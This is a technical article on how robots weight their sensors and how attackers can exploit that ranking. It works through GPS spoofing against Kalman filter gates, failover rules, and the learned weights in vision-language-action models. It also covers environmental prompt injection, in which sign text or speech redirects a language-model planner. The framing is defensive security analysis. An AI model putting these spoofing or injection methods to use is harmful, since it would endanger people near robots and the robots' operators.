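# Sensor trust hierarchy exploitation in robots and embodied AI

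## How robots weigh their sensors

A robot's sensor trust hierarchy, or trust ranking, is the order of its inputs by how much they influence its estimates and actions. Programmers may write this order into the software as an explicit rule. It may also result from a filter's settings or a neural network's training, in which case it may never have been written down. The ranking matters for security because an attacker who can falsify the most influential input can steer the robot without breaking into its software.

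Researchers studied how robots should choose between sensors before they worried about attackers. Hughes (1993), in *Sensor confidence in sensor integration tasks*, defined sensor confidence as the trust a system places in a sensor because of how well that sensor performs. Hughes argued that a robot that can judge this can pick the right sensors for a task and tell whether two sensors conflict because one is performing badly. The paper focused on poor performance in unfamiliar surroundings. Choosing between sensors is harder when an attacker is deliberately deceiving the robot.

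### A delivery robot and its inputs

A hypothetical robot carries parcels along pavements at walking pace. It has a GPS receiver, a LiDAR (a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses), cameras, wheel encoders that count wheel rotation, an inertial unit that senses acceleration and turning, a microphone, and a planner built on a large language model. Most of this equipment is ordinary. *Development of a ROS-based Architecture for Intelligent Autonomous on Demand Last Mile* (2023) describes a delivery robot with LiDAR, GPS, an inertial unit, a depth camera, and encoders for steering and propulsion. The language model is the newer part. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) lists delivery robots among the machines increasingly run by models that can process both images and text.

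Wheel encoders and inertial units provide proprioception, a robot's measurement of its own body. The other sensors look outward.

| Input | What it measures | How it goes wrong by accident | What a spoofed reading might indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Position, from satellite signals | Delay, noise, reflections off buildings | The robot is two metres to the left of its true position |
| LiDAR | Distance to nearby surfaces | Misses small or thin objects | An obstacle where the pavement is clear |
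| Cameras | Light, from which software recognises pavement, cars and text | Glare, shadow, unfamiliar surfaces | A car that is not there, or no car where there is one |
| Wheel encoders | Wheel rotation, and so distance travelled | Wheels slip on wet ground | The robot has moved further than it has |
| Inertial unit | Acceleration and rate of turn | Small errors that add up | The robot is turning when it is going straight |
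| Microphone | Sound, including speech | Traffic noise, misheard words | An instruction that nobody spoke |

Accidental sensor errors are common enough to shape a robot's design. Sorokin, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Navigate Sidewalks in Outdoor Environments*, walked a four-legged robot along 3.2 kilometres of pavements and trails in Atlanta. They stopped work on a controller that used their infrared depth camera because the camera worked poorly in direct sunlight. For long routes they rejected visual odometry, which estimates movement from successive camera images, because its errors accumulate. They used a phone's GPS instead, despite its delay and noise. The phone worked badly on the robot, probably because every footfall shook it, so a person carried it alongside.

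Their trials also show how much depends on the software behind a sensor. A controller that took raw colour images succeeded in 73% of validation runs in simulation but in only 25% of runs on a real pavement. Another controller used the same camera but took the output of an intermediate layer of an image-recognition network, and it succeeded in 78% of runs in simulation and 83% on the pavement. The 83% reflects three failures, which implies only about 18 runs. *Sensors and Sensing* (Murphy, 2019) separates the sensor, which supplies raw data, from sensing, which adds the algorithms that turn data into a picture of the world. A trust ranking usually applies to the combined result, so an attacker can target either the sensor or the algorithms.

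Spoofing means making a sensor report a plausible but false value. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a review of weaknesses in sensor hardware, distinguishes it from denial of service, in which noise makes the measurement unusable. If jamming blocks the delivery robot's GPS, the software can detect the loss and fall back on other inputs, whereas a spoofed GPS keeps its place in the ranking and its influence.

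Researchers disagree about what counts as spoofing. Xiao and colleagues exclude objects that an attacker designs to fool image-recognition software, since these exploit no flaw in the sensor. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a broader survey, includes adversarial objects placed in the scene. The broader definition seems more helpful to someone securing a robot, because the robot will brake for a false obstacle however it got into the data.

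A single spoofed reading may look exactly like an accident. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, point out that a hostile laser pulse and an accidental reflection can trigger the same failure of perception. An attacker, however, chooses which sensor errs, in which direction, by how much and when.

### Crossing a driveway

Driveways, where the pavement slopes to let cars reach a building, were a main reason people had to take over from the robot in Atlanta. The training data contained no driveways, and the controller often mistook them for pavement and turned along them.

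Suppose the delivery robot is approaching a driveway while a car reverses out. It starts with raw readings: satellite timings, laser distances, pixels, wheel counts and a rate of turn. Recognition software then labels regions of the camera image as pavement, driveway and vehicle, and groups the LiDAR points into objects with distances.

The robot works out where it is by sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. Fusion usually alternates between two steps. RTKdata's *Sensor Fusion Robotics and GNSS RTK for Reliable Localization in 2026*, a vendor's guide, describes them as predicting the robot's state with a model of its motion and then correcting the prediction with a measurement. Stated uncertainties express how far to trust each source. In the delivery robot, the wheel encoders and inertial unit update the estimate between GPS fixes. Suppose they place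 the driveway 10 metres ahead, and the next GPS fix places it 12 metres ahead. If the GPS fix is given a weight of one fifth, the new estimate is 10.4 metres. A Kalman filter, a widely used fusion method, calculates that weight from the stated uncertainties.

The planner then receives the delivery address, standing rules such as keeping to the pavement, and a description of the scene, in which a vehicle is moving across the driveway ahead. It selects an action, in this case waiting. A controller turns "wait" into wheel speeds, the wheels stop, and the encoders confirm that they have stopped. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same division into perception, reasoning, and planning and control.

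Some robots merge most of these stages. A vision-language-action (VLA) model, such as RT-2 or OpenVLA, is a neural network that turns camera images, a language instruction and often the robot's own state into movements. A robot that runs on one may have no separate position estimate or list of obstacles for an engineer to inspect, and the weight of each input is set somewhere in the trained parameters. Feng and colleagues describe how spoofed signals corrupt a VLA model's internal representations, which can create false objects, hide hazards and change the actions that follow.

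In either design, a single false reading can pass through every later component even when each one works as intended. If spoofed LiDAR points place a car on the driveway, the recognition software reports a car and the planner correctly keeps the robot waiting until the points disappear. If the cameras and LiDAR both miss a real car, the planner lets the robot proceed, which is also correct given the data it received.

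The example also shows that a robot ranks its sensors separately for each decision it makes. It relies heavily on GPS to work out which street it is on, but not at all to tell whether a car is coming. *Design and Development of Autonomous Delivery Robot* (2021) describes a robot with a cheap infrared sensor that only detects objects 4 to 30 centimetres away. The sensor is useless for navigation, but the design uses it as the last safeguard against collisions.

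These rankings can conflict within one robot. The Atlanta robot's learned controller often stayed on the pavement even when localization failed, which Sorokin and colleagues took as a sign that it prioritized the pavement boundary over the goal. But a simple hand-written rule switched the robot to the next waypoint once its estimated position was within two metres of the current one. When GPS lagged or jumped, that rule could send the robot off the pavement anyway. An engineer who examined only the learned controller would have underestimated how much the robot depended on GPS.

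### Why designers rank inputs, and what the ranking assumes

A robot has to keep moving even though its sensors constantly disagree, so designers give more weight to the inputs that have proved more accurate. Weighting all inputs equally would waste the accurate ones. If matching LiDAR scans to a map gives a position with a typical error of 10 centimetres, and GPS gives one with a typical error of 3 metres, a plain average of the two has a typical error of about 1.5 metres, far worse than the LiDAR alone. Voting does not help much either, because it needs at least three independent measurements of the same thing, which a delivery robot rarely has.

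Weighting sensors by their past performance works well when errors are random, scatter evenly around the true value, and are independent between sensors. Under those conditions, the errors largely cancel over time, and weights that suited past readings also suit the next minute's. An attacker can introduce errors that violate any of these conditions.

If every GPS fix places the robot 2 metres to the left of its true position, the filter that gives GPS a weight of one fifth shifts its estimate by 40 centimetres after the first fix. The second fix closes a fifth of the remaining gap, which brings the shift to 72 centimetres. After ten fixes the estimate is about 1.8 metres off, so the low weight has only delayed the error. The wheel encoders and inertial unit cannot correct it because they measure movement, not position on the map. The filter treats the growing discrepancy as its own drift,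 which GPS is meant to correct. A LiDAR match to the map could hold the estimate in place if it carries enough weight at that moment.

The dominant sensor, the input with the most influence at a given moment, changes with circumstances. Xiao and colleagues summarise work by Shen and others on an autonomous-driving system that fused GPS, LiDAR and inertial data. When the inertial and LiDAR measurements were both highly uncertain, GPS became dominant, and GPS spoofing could then take over the combined estimate. Unlike random noise, an attacker can wait for a stretch of road where the other sensors are uncertain. Xiao and colleagues also cite Nashimoto and others, who found that spoofing a single sensor could corrupt a tilt estimate drawn from a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer.

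An attacker can also choose the size of the error. Many filters include an outlier gate, a test that rejects measurements too far from the prediction. This works well against a GPS fix that suddenly jumps across the street. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) considers an attacker who knows a monitor is in use and reduces the error in the false positions until they look nearly normal, while still influencing which robot gets which task.

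Rate sensors need particular care because their errors add up over time. If a gyroscope reports a turn of one degree per second while the robot is heading straight, and nothing else corrects the heading estimate, the estimate is off by 10 degrees after 10 seconds. A robot that then steers by that estimate for 10 metres, with no further error, ends up about 1.7 metres to the side. Feedback control makes this worse because the controller steers to cancel a turn that never happened.

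Fusion still has real benefits, according to Xiao and colleagues: sensors can check one another, attacking several at once is difficult, and feedback control tolerates a good deal of rapid noise. These benefits are largest when the attacker can reach only a low-weight input and smallest when the attacker can reach the dominant sensor, because the others cannot outweigh it.

### Reports and orders

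The sensor readings discussed so far describe the world, and a false one leads the robot to do something that would be sensible if the reading were true. A microphone can also pick up commands, such as someone shouting "stop". A command is neither true nor false, so the robot has to determine whether that speaker is allowed to give that particular command.

Reports and orders therefore need different checks. A robot can test a report against its other sensors. For example, LiDAR can help show whether a car in the camera image exists. No sensor reading by itself can establish that an order has authority, which depends on what is being ordered as well as who is speaking. It seems reasonable for a delivery robot to obey "stop" from any passer-by but "follow me" from almost nobody.

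A sign read by a robot's camera can contain both a report and an order. Suppose a board beside the driveway reads "Pavement closed, use other side". The first half is a report, which the LiDAR might support by detecting a barrier, and the second half is an order. A conventional robot would match the board against a fixed list of signs, each with a response that a designer chose in advance. A language-model planner can handle boards that no designer foresaw, which is much of its appeal, but it receives the board's words as text alongside its delivery task and safety rules. Ma and colleagues attribute prompt injection to this lack of strict isolation between a system's own rules and inputs from users or surroundings. In environmental prompt injection, the attacker places words where a robot will see or hear them, so that its language model treats them as instructions.

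The camera works correctly in such an attack. It records a real board with those words on it, so a defence that only checks whether the image is genuine will not stop the attack. Ignoring all signs would not work either, because the robot needs to follow signs from real roadworks crews, who are also strangers to it.

Published threat models categorize attacks on robots differently. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) groups deceptive signage with attacks on GPS, LiDAR and inertial sensors, as ways of corrupting what the robot perceives. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates sensor spoofing, which targets sensor data, from command injection, which targets the execution of actions. A sign can belong to both categories, so anyone who reviews a robot should check which kinds of commands its cameras and microphone can pass on.

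### The phrase "sensor trust hierarchy"

Failure-First, a project that writes attack scenarios for robots and other embodied AI, compares six attack families and names the "sensor input trust hierarchy" as the main target of one, the Sensor Spoofing Attack. Its *Six New Attack Families* explains that this family tests how an agent resolves conflicting inputs. It lists ten sensor types, from GPS and LiDAR to barometric and thermal sensors.

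The comparison lists 20 scenarios for the family but no recorded test runs. It still rates the severity as high, and notes that this rating is expert judgment. As a defence, it suggests a formal arbitration policy, which is a set of written rules for what a robot does when its inputs disagree. This is sensible, but the project has no results showing that it works. The scenarios are also text prompts, so running them would show how a language model responds to a description of conflicting sensors, not how a fusion filter behaves. *Failure-First Embodied AI Adversarial Scenario Dataset* (Wedd, 2025) similarly warns that the project's text-only episodes cannot replace tests on real robots.

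There are smaller reasons for caution. The comparison's summary counts 100 scenarios across the six families, but the rows of its table add up to 130. Failure-First's *Attack combination theory* gives the same family a different target, "sensor integrity verification", which concerns whether a reading is genuine rather than how much weight it gets. Adrian Wedd is the only human on the project, so any human review falls to him. The other team members on Failure-First's staff page are sessions of Claude Code, an AI coding agent, with assigned roles.

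"Sensor trust hierarchy exploitation" is a useful label for a real problem, but evidence that such attacks work has to come from experiments on sensor fusion, such as those of Nashimoto and Shen, and from newer work on learned robot controllers. *Phantom Menace*, for instance, simulated six attacks on cameras and two on microphones against vision-language-action (VLA) models, and validated them on real robots.

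## Finding out which input a robot will believe

The trust ranking on a working robot may differ from the one its designers intended, so an engineer has to examine the robot itself to find it. The ranking can take four forms. A filter gives each measurement a numerical weight. Fixed rules rank inputs by priority and specify a substitute for any that fail. In a neural network, the ranking is contained in weights learned during training. A language-model planner receives its inputs as text, so an input's influence depends partly on where and how it appears in the prompt.

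The delivery robot uses all four, so its engineer needs the filter's settings and logs, the configuration files, a way to run the trained models on altered data, and a record of the exact text that reaches the planner.

### The weight a filter gives each measurement

A Kalman filter calculates how far to move its estimate towards each new measurement. For a single quantity, such as the robot's sideways position on the pavement, the weight is the Kalman gain:

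K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. Variance is the square of the typical error, so a GPS receiver with a typical error of 30 centimetres has an R of 0.09 m². If the filter predicts position x and GPS reports position z, the estimate moves by K(z − x). The gain K ranges from 0, where the filter ignores the measurement, to 1, where it replaces its prediction with the measurement.

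Real filters track many quantities at once and use matrices in place of P and R, but the same principle applies. It also applies to most robots that fuse sensors to find their position. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) found that 14 of the 18 papers on such fusion at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019 used some kind of Kalman filter. This study is also the source of the autonomous-driving result that Xiao and colleagues summarised.

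Many of these filters also have an outlier gate. A common version is the chi-squared test, which compares the square of the error with the variance the filter expects. Shen and colleagues give its usual threshold as 3.841. For a single quantity, the filter then accepts a measurement only if

|z − x| ≤ √(3.841(P + R))

With this threshold, the gate rejects about 5% of genuine readings if errors are normally distributed and P and R are correct.

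Suppose the delivery robot is passing a row of shopfronts that its LiDAR can match to the map. P is 0.01 m², which corresponds to a typical error of 10 centimetres, and R for GPS is 0.09 m², so the gain for GPS is 0.1. The gate accepts a GPS reading up to 0.62 metres from the prediction, and a reading at that limit moves the estimate by 0.06 metres.

The robot then crosses an open square where the LiDAR has nothing to match. Small errors from the wheels and the inertial unit accumulate, and P rises to 0.09 m². The gain for GPS is now 0.5. The gate accepts errors of up to 0.83 metres, so one accepted reading can move the estimate by up to 0.42 metres.

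The GPS receiver has not changed. The gate is only a third wider, but the largest possible shift is nearly seven times as big because it is the weight multiplied by the gate width, and both have increased. A document that lists GPS as a low-trust sensor would be accurate beside the shopfronts but not in the square. The ranking changes from moment to moment, and outside measurements rank highest when the filter's own prediction is most uncertain.

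The shopfront figure is realistic. Shen and colleagues tested the fusion software from Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, and found that the first false GPS reading could shift the position estimate by at most 0.06 metres, which LiDAR readings then quickly corrected. Once GPS became dominant, however, the software's filter could reject LiDAR readings. They call this the take-over effect.

LiDAR could correct the shift partly because it supplied five readings for every one from GPS. At a constant gain of 0.3, one reading removes 30% of an error and five remove 83%. An engineer should therefore record each sensor's reading rate as well as its gain.

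P is also a poor guide to whether the estimate is right, because each accepted reading multiplies P by 1 − K regardless of the reading's value. If the filter accepts a false GPS reading in the square, P falls from 0.09 to 0.045 m². This indicates less uncertainty, even though the estimated position may now be 42 centimetres further from the truth.

### Where the numbers come from

R often comes from the sensor. A reply in the forum thread *Why decrease EKF2_GPS_V_NOISE and EKF2_GPS_P_NOISE Parameters when using RTK GPS* explains that the GPS receiver reports its own accuracy, and that PX4, open-source autopilot software used mostly on drones, uses this figure to weight the reading. PX4 also sets a minimum for the reported error, in case the receiver underestimates it.

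That minimum affects security. If the receiver beside the shopfronts reports an R of 0.01 m² instead of 0.09 m², the gain rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The gate narrows to 0.28 metres, but the largest shift more than doubles, to 0.14 metres. The same forum reply recommends lowering the minimum for receivers that use RTK, a correction service that makes GPS far more accurate. This is reasonable for accuracy, but it also moves GPS up the trust ranking.

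On a robot that runs ROS, a widely used collection of open-source robot software, most of the ranking is in one configuration file. ROS's *State Estimation Nodes* documents the settings for its standard position filters:

- A list of 15 yes-or-no values for each sensor controls which quantities it may change, such as position, heading or speed. A "no" removes the sensor's direct influence on that quantity.
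- The process noise controls how fast P grows between measurements. A higher value gives every measurement more weight.
- The initial value of P controls how quickly the filter accepts its first measurements.
- A rejection threshold for each sensor sets the outlier gate. If nobody sets it, the default is the largest number the software can represent, so in practice there is no gate.

The sensor's messages supply the remaining information, because they carry the variance that the filter uses as R. ROS's *Preparing Your Data for Use with robot_localization* warns about sensors that under-report it. If a driver leaves the variance at zero, the filter substitutes a small value, which gives that sensor almost complete control over the estimate of the quantity it measures. A missing variance could therefore put a sensor at the top of the ranking by accident.

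A robot may also run two filters that rank its sensors differently. For robots that use GPS, ROS documentation describes one position estimate that includes GPS and may jump, and another that excludes it and drifts smoothly. In the delivery robot, GPS might dominate the estimate used to pick the street but have no effect on the one used to steer around a lamp post. The engineer has to check which estimate each part of the software uses.

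Gate width varies widely between products. FusionCore, a newer open-source filter for ROS, sets its threshold so that the gate rejects only one genuine reading in a thousand, according to its *how it works* documentation. PX4 defines gate width in standard deviations, and its code defaults to 2.6 for heading, 3 for the magnetometer and 5 for airspeed. The table applies several widths to the delivery robot's GPS.

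| Gate | Beside the shopfronts (P = 0.01 m²) | In the open square (P = 0.09 m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects 5% of honest readings | Admits 0.62 m, largest shift 0.06 m | Admits 0.83 m, largest shift 0.42 m |
| Rejects 0.1% of honest readings | Admits 1.04 m, largest shift 0.10 m | Admits 1.40 m, largest shift 0.70 m |
| Five standard deviations | Admits 1.58 m, largest shift 0.16 m | Admits 2.12 m, largest shift 1.06 m |
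| No gate | Admits any error, shift is a tenth of it | Admits any error, shift is half of it |

The engineer also needs logs from real journeys, because the settings alone don't show what P was at a given moment. PX4 logs the variance of each estimated quantity, which corresponds to P, and the variance of the gap between measurement and prediction, which corresponds to P + R. Dividing the first by the second gives an approximate gain, as long as both values come from just before the update. PX4 also logs how close each measurement came to its gate. Plotting these values along a delivery route would show where GPS starts to dominate the estimate.

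The inertial unit does not appear in such a plot. PX4 uses inertial data only to make the prediction, not as a measurement to compare with it, so the data has no Kalman gain and does not pass through a gate of this kind. Ranking the inputs by gain would therefore leave out the inertial unit. In *CONFUSENSE*, Erba, Castellanos and colleagues describe it as the highest-priority sensor in the estimator of ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot.

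Routine maintenance can also change the ranking. Vibration can make a drone's position estimate drift, and if better mounting doesn't fix this, PX4's manual suggests raising the noise settings for the accelerometer and gyroscope. According to the manual, this also makes the filter more vulnerable to GPS glitches. A technician who fixes a delivery robot this way gives GPS more influence, probably without thinking of it as a security change.

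### After repeated rejections

A gate that never loosens could lock out a good sensor. *Analysis on FusionCore vs robot_localization* describes how FusionCore's developer ran into this problem while comparing FusionCore with the standard ROS filter. FusionCore was more accurate on five of six recorded journeys. On the sixth, GPS was poor for a long stretch. FusionCore rejected some fixes and its estimate drifted, which made later fixes look even worse, so it rejected those too. The ROS filter ran without a gate and recovered as soon as the signal improved.

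To solve this, the developer made the filter increase the process noise after a set number of rejections in a row. P then grows, the gate widens, and eventually the filter accepts GPS again. On the sixth journey this cut the error from 61.4 to 28.7 metres, although the filter without a gate still did better.

This solution weakens security. Suppose the delivery robot is beside the shopfronts and its GPS is consistently wrong by 1 metre. The gate of 0.62 metres rejects the first readings. If the rejections cause P to grow to about 0.17 m², the gate reaches 1 metre and the filter accepts the next reading. By then the gain is 0.65, so that single reading moves the estimate by 65 centimetres. Accurate LiDAR matches would slow or prevent the growth of P, but there are none in the open square.

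If PX4 rejects a sensor for long enough, it may reset its estimate to match that sensor, which amounts to a gain of 1. In the default mode, it resets horizontal position to GPS when it has no other source of that position. An alternative mode, meant for places where GPS may be lost indefinitely, does so only if there is also no other source of velocity. According to the manual, switching on a faulty GPS mid-flight in the default mode makes the vehicle reset to the false position.

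Neither design is a mistake. A robot that could never readmit GPS would be stranded after bad readings in a single tunnel. But an engineer who only tests whether the gate rejects a single false reading learns little about how the robot handles one that lasts for a minute.

### Priority and failover rules

Fixed rules are the easiest rankings to find because they are written down. ArduPilot's *GPS / Non-GPS Transitions* gives a typical default in which horizontal position and velocity come from GPS, height from a barometer, and heading from a compass. A vehicle can store up to three such sets of sources, one of which might be for indoor use without GPS.

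The engineer should also find out who can switch between the sets. According to ArduPilot's *EKF Source Selection and Switching*, an operator can switch them from the radio control, and a ground station or another computer on the vehicle can do so by sending a message. Anyone who could forge that message could change which sensor the vehicle relies on most without falsifying any readings.

Failover rules decide which sensor takes over when another fails, so it matters how they define failure. With two GPS receivers, PX4 uses the preferred one while it sends data and has at least a three-dimensional fix. Otherwise it picks the receiver with the better fix type or, if the fix types are equal, the one using more satellites. When it switches receivers, it resets its horizontal position to match the new receiver's.

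All of these criteria measure the quality of the signal, not whether the position is correct. A spoofed receiver that reports a good fix stays selected, while a second receiver with the correct position stays in reserve. In PX4's basic setup, the software selects sensors before their data reaches the filter. According to PX4's manual, this setup protects against loss of data but not against a sensor that supplies inaccurate data.

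ArduPilot and PX4 can both run several filters side by side. ArduPilot's *EKF3 Affinity and Lane Switching* describes one filter for each inertial unit in use, with one in control and the others ready to take over. PX4 can run a filter for every combination of inertial unit and magnetometer, so two of each make four filters, and it chooses the one whose data is most consistent. Running several filters helps against a fault in one inertial unit, but much less against false GPS data if they all use the same GPS receiver.

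Some rules rank commands instead of measurements. In the sample configuration of ROS's *twist mux controller*, a component that chooses between competing movement commands, manual control has priority 100, the autonomous system has 10 and an "unknown" source has 1. The controller ignores a source that has sent nothing for 0.2 seconds. It identifies each source by the channel its commands arrive on, so any program that can write to the manual channel outranks the delivery robot's planner. If commands stop arriving on both the manual and autonomous channels, the unknown source takes control. An engineer who finds such an entry should ask what it is for and delete it if nobody knows.

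Written rules can still differ from what the robot does. The ArduPilot page on switching filters includes the note "The source code is the truth." The safest way to confirm a failover rule is to disconnect the preferred sensor on a stationary robot, then reconnect it and feed it plausible but wrong data. A robot that handles the disconnection perfectly may still fail when the data is wrong.

### Weights that a neural network has learned

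An engineer cannot look up a gain in a neural network, and the influence of one input depends on what the other inputs contain. The practical approach is to change one input and observe how the output changes.

In a masking test, the engineer blanks one input and leaves the others unchanged, for example by making the camera image uniformly grey or removing every point from the LiDAR scan. In a replacement test, the engineer swaps one input for a real one from another moment. For example, a recording might show the delivery robot waiting at a driveway while a car reverses out. The engineer keeps the LiDAR data, which contains the car, and substitutes a camera image of the same driveway when it was empty. If the controller now drives on, the camera outweighs the LiDAR in that situation. The opposite swap, with the car in the image but not in the LiDAR data, tests whether the LiDAR can outweigh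 the camera.

Masking an input shows how much the model's performance depends on having it. Replacing the input with a false but plausible one shows how far it can steer the model, which is closer to what an attacker does. The two tests can give different results. If the camera and the LiDAR both show the car, masking either one may change nothing because the other still shows it, and an engineer could conclude that neither matters much. Yet a false camera image of an empty driveway might still be enough to set the robot moving.

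Masking can also mislead because a plain grey image is unlike the network's training data, so the network may be reacting to the strange image rather than to the missing information. Replacement mostly avoids this by using real data, but the combination of inputs can still be unfamiliar. It is worth trying several kinds of mask and several substitute images before drawing a conclusion.

*Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) shows that ranking inputs by how well a network performs without them can mislead. The paper tested six networks that combine cameras and LiDAR to detect objects around a car. Changes to the camera images alone were enough to compromise all six, even though the camera would rank as the less important input, because such networks do much better with LiDAR alone than with cameras alone.

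One reason for such a gap is that tests usually report an average. For example, driveways might make up 2% of the delivery robot's route. If replacing the camera image changes the decision to stop or go at 90% of driveway moments and 0.2% of all other moments, it changes the decision only about 2% of the time over the whole route. This average makes the camera look almost irrelevant, even though it nearly always determines the decision at driveways, where a wrong decision could put the robot under a car.

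An engineer should therefore break the results down by situation, at least into driveways, road crossings, open spaces, strong glare and darkness. Rare situations need extra recordings, because a random sample of the route would contain too few. Recording the largest change in each group alongside the average also helps. With a VLA model, the same tests should cover the language instruction and the robot's measurements of its own body as well as the images.

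Real failures sometimes provide this kind of test for free, as the GPS errors did on the four-legged robot in Atlanta.

Even a large set of replacement images covers only the changes someone thought to try. Cheng and colleagues define an image region's sensitivity as the greatest effect any change there could have. They search for the most sensitive regions by using optimisation to look for changes that make the network miss objects, with a penalty for altering more of the image than necessary. The search takes thousands of steps and requires access to the network's internals, which the robot's maker should have.

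They also caution against the popular shortcut of using explanation tools such as GradCAM, which produce heatmaps of the image regions that contributed most to a network's decision. One object detector was also sensitive to the road surface, where changes could hide nearby objects, although one would expect a heatmap to highlight the objects themselves. An attacker wants to know how changing the image would change the decision, whereas a heatmap explains the decision about the image as it is.

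### An input's place in the prompt

The delivery robot's planner receives a text prompt containing the delivery task, the standing rules, the robot's position, a list of nearby objects, the words on any signs and a transcript of recent speech. No formula sets how much weight the planner gives each line. The engineer can start by saving the complete prompt at many points on a real journey and tracing each line back to the sensor or person it came from.

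How the prompt is written often matters more than the model's internal preferences, because the software that writes it has already done some of the ranking. If it lists only the five nearest objects, a fast car further away has no influence on the plan. If it updates the camera description every second but the position only every ten seconds, the planner may be comparing the current scene with a position some metres behind the robot.

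The software may also discard the uncertainty that the filter calculated. The prompt might contain the same sentence, that the robot is on the north pavement of Mill Road, whether the robot is beside the shopfronts or in the open square. The variance of the position is nine times higher in the square, but the planner cannot account for this. Adding the uncertainty to the sentence would help only if the planner used it properly, which tests would have to confirm.

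Labels and wording can create a ranking too. A language model will probably give more weight to a line headed "confirmed position" than to one headed "camera guess", regardless of which is more accurate. The prompt may also contain an explicit rule, such as that the map takes precedence over the camera. The model may follow this rule in most cases but not all, unlike a conventional program, which always applies the priorities in its configuration file.

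Replacement tests also work here. The engineer gives the planner a position line that puts the robot on the pavement and a camera line that puts it on the road, and notes which one the chosen action fits. The engineer then reverses the order of the lines, swaps their labels and rewords them without changing their meaning. If changing only the order changes the action, the order is part of the ranking, even though nobody intended that. The engineer should run each version many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and should repeat the tests whenever the model or the prompt template changes.

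These tests cover reports about the world, but sign text and speech can also contain orders, and developers train many language models to rank instructions by who gave them. The trust map only has to record which lines of the prompt an outsider can write.

### A trust map for the delivery robot

A trust map puts the findings in one table. The entries below are for a robot with the following design, and would differ for another. The position filter uses the inertial unit and wheel encoders to predict position, and GPS and LiDAR map matches to correct the prediction. A fixed rule stops the wheels if the LiDAR detects anything within a metre ahead. A neural network labels the camera image, and the language-model planner receives object labels, sign text and speech.

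| Input | What it can change | When it dominates | What can contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS position | Estimated position, choice of street and next waypoint | In open spaces, at start-up, and after long rejection if the filter readmits it | LiDAR map matches; encoders and inertial unit, but only for sudden jumps |
| GPS receiver's stated accuracy | The weight of every GPS reading | Whenever the filter uses it without a minimum error | A minimum in the settings; long-term comparison with LiDAR |
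| LiDAR | Estimated position, list of obstacles, the stop rule | For position, beside distinctive buildings; for stopping, always | GPS for large position errors; cameras for obstacles, although they cannot cancel a stop |
| Camera image | Labels for pavement, driveway and vehicles; steering | Where pavement and road are level, and for traffic beyond LiDAR range | LiDAR for solid objects within range; the stored map for pavement edges |
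| Text on signs | The planner's route and its decision to wait or go | When the planner receives the words in full and no rule limits their effect | LiDAR or the map for a claim about a barrier; no sensor for an order |
| Wheel encoders | Estimated speed and distance travelled | Between position fixes, especially in the open square | Inertial unit for sudden slips; GPS and LiDAR over longer distances |
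| Inertial unit | Estimated heading and the filter's prediction | Over short periods, everywhere | The difference between left and right wheel speeds; LiDAR map matches |
| Microphone | Stopping, and the planner's current task | When the planner treats speech as an instruction | No sensor; only a check on who is speaking and what they may order |

The last column needs the most scrutiny, because one input can contradict another only if the two are independent. PX4 corrects slow drift in its barometer by comparing it with GPS height. If GPS height were false, the correction would gradually pull the barometer towards the same error, so their agreement would not show that the height was correct. LiDAR map matching can have a similar weakness if it searches only near the filter's current position estimate. For each entry in the column, the engineer should falsify the first input in simulation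 and check that the second disagrees.

The first column can also be too narrow. Xiao and colleagues describe sensors that respond to signals they were not meant to measure. Microphones can pick up commands from ultrasound or laser light, and sound can disturb the tiny vibrating parts inside gyroscopes and accelerometers. The microphone row therefore includes speech that no bystander would hear, and two identical inertial units may fail together if the same sound reaches both.

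Each row should also name the software version and the test or log that supports it, so that later engineers can tell measurements from guesses. In this map, the filter's logs would support the claim that GPS dominates in the open square. Repeated tests of one version of the planner would support the entry for sign text, which would expire with the next update.

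## Working out what an attacker must know and reach

The trust map shows which inputs can steer the delivery robot, but not how hard each one is to falsify. In the open square, for example, the robot relies mainly on GPS, but an attacker can exploit this only if they can transmit a false satellite signal there while the robot is crossing. To judge a threat, the engineer has to estimate what the attacker would need to know, how close they would have to get and what equipment they would need.

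### Four kinds of knowledge

Researchers usually call an attack "white-box" if it requires inside knowledge of the target and "black-box" if it does not, but they apply these labels to different things. Xiao and colleagues use them for knowledge of the sensor, while *Safety in Embodied AI* uses them for access to a neural network. *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness* (Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) uses them for knowledge of a vehicle's hardware, software and surroundings, so the same attack could be black-box in one study and white-box in another. It is clearer to ask separately whether the attacker must know how the sensor hardware responds to false signals, how the robot combines its inputs, when it is uncertain, and where it is and what it is doing.

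Knowledge of the hardware matters most when sensor models differ. Sound disturbs a gyroscope only near its resonant frequency, so an attacker has to know or measure that frequency. According to Xiao and colleagues, most studies assume that attackers can learn such details by reading documentation or examining an identical device. Delivery robots also operate in public, where anyone can photograph their sensors. Some attacks need little of this knowledge. Civilian GPS signals follow a published format and most receivers do not authenticate them, and a printed sign can work on any camera that captures it legibly.

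How a robot combines its inputs may be public too. ArduPilot and PX4 publish their source code and default settings, so an attacker can look up the outlier gates of any robot that keeps the defaults. If the software is closed, an attacker can experiment on another robot of the same model. To attack a neural network, an attacker can use a public model to design a patch, a printed pattern meant to mislead image recognition, and hope that it also works on the robot's network. *Safety in Embodied AI* lists 14 physical attacks on camera-based recognition, six of which need no access to the target network's internals. CHAI, an attack that uses misleading signs, needs only the model's responses. An attacker can also do without this knowledge by choosing an input that no other input contradicts, such as GPS just after start-up.

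The robot's uncertainty is harder to observe, because the filter's variance is stored only in the robot's memory and logs. But the surroundings are a strong clue. Anyone who knows how LiDAR matching works could look at a street map and pick out an open square as a place where GPS has more influence. FusionRipper, the attack that Shen and colleagues designed against fused position estimates, has to track the vehicle. An attacker who sends a false signal along the whole route doesn't need to know when the robot is uncertain, because it will eventually become uncertain, but a longer attack is easier to detect.

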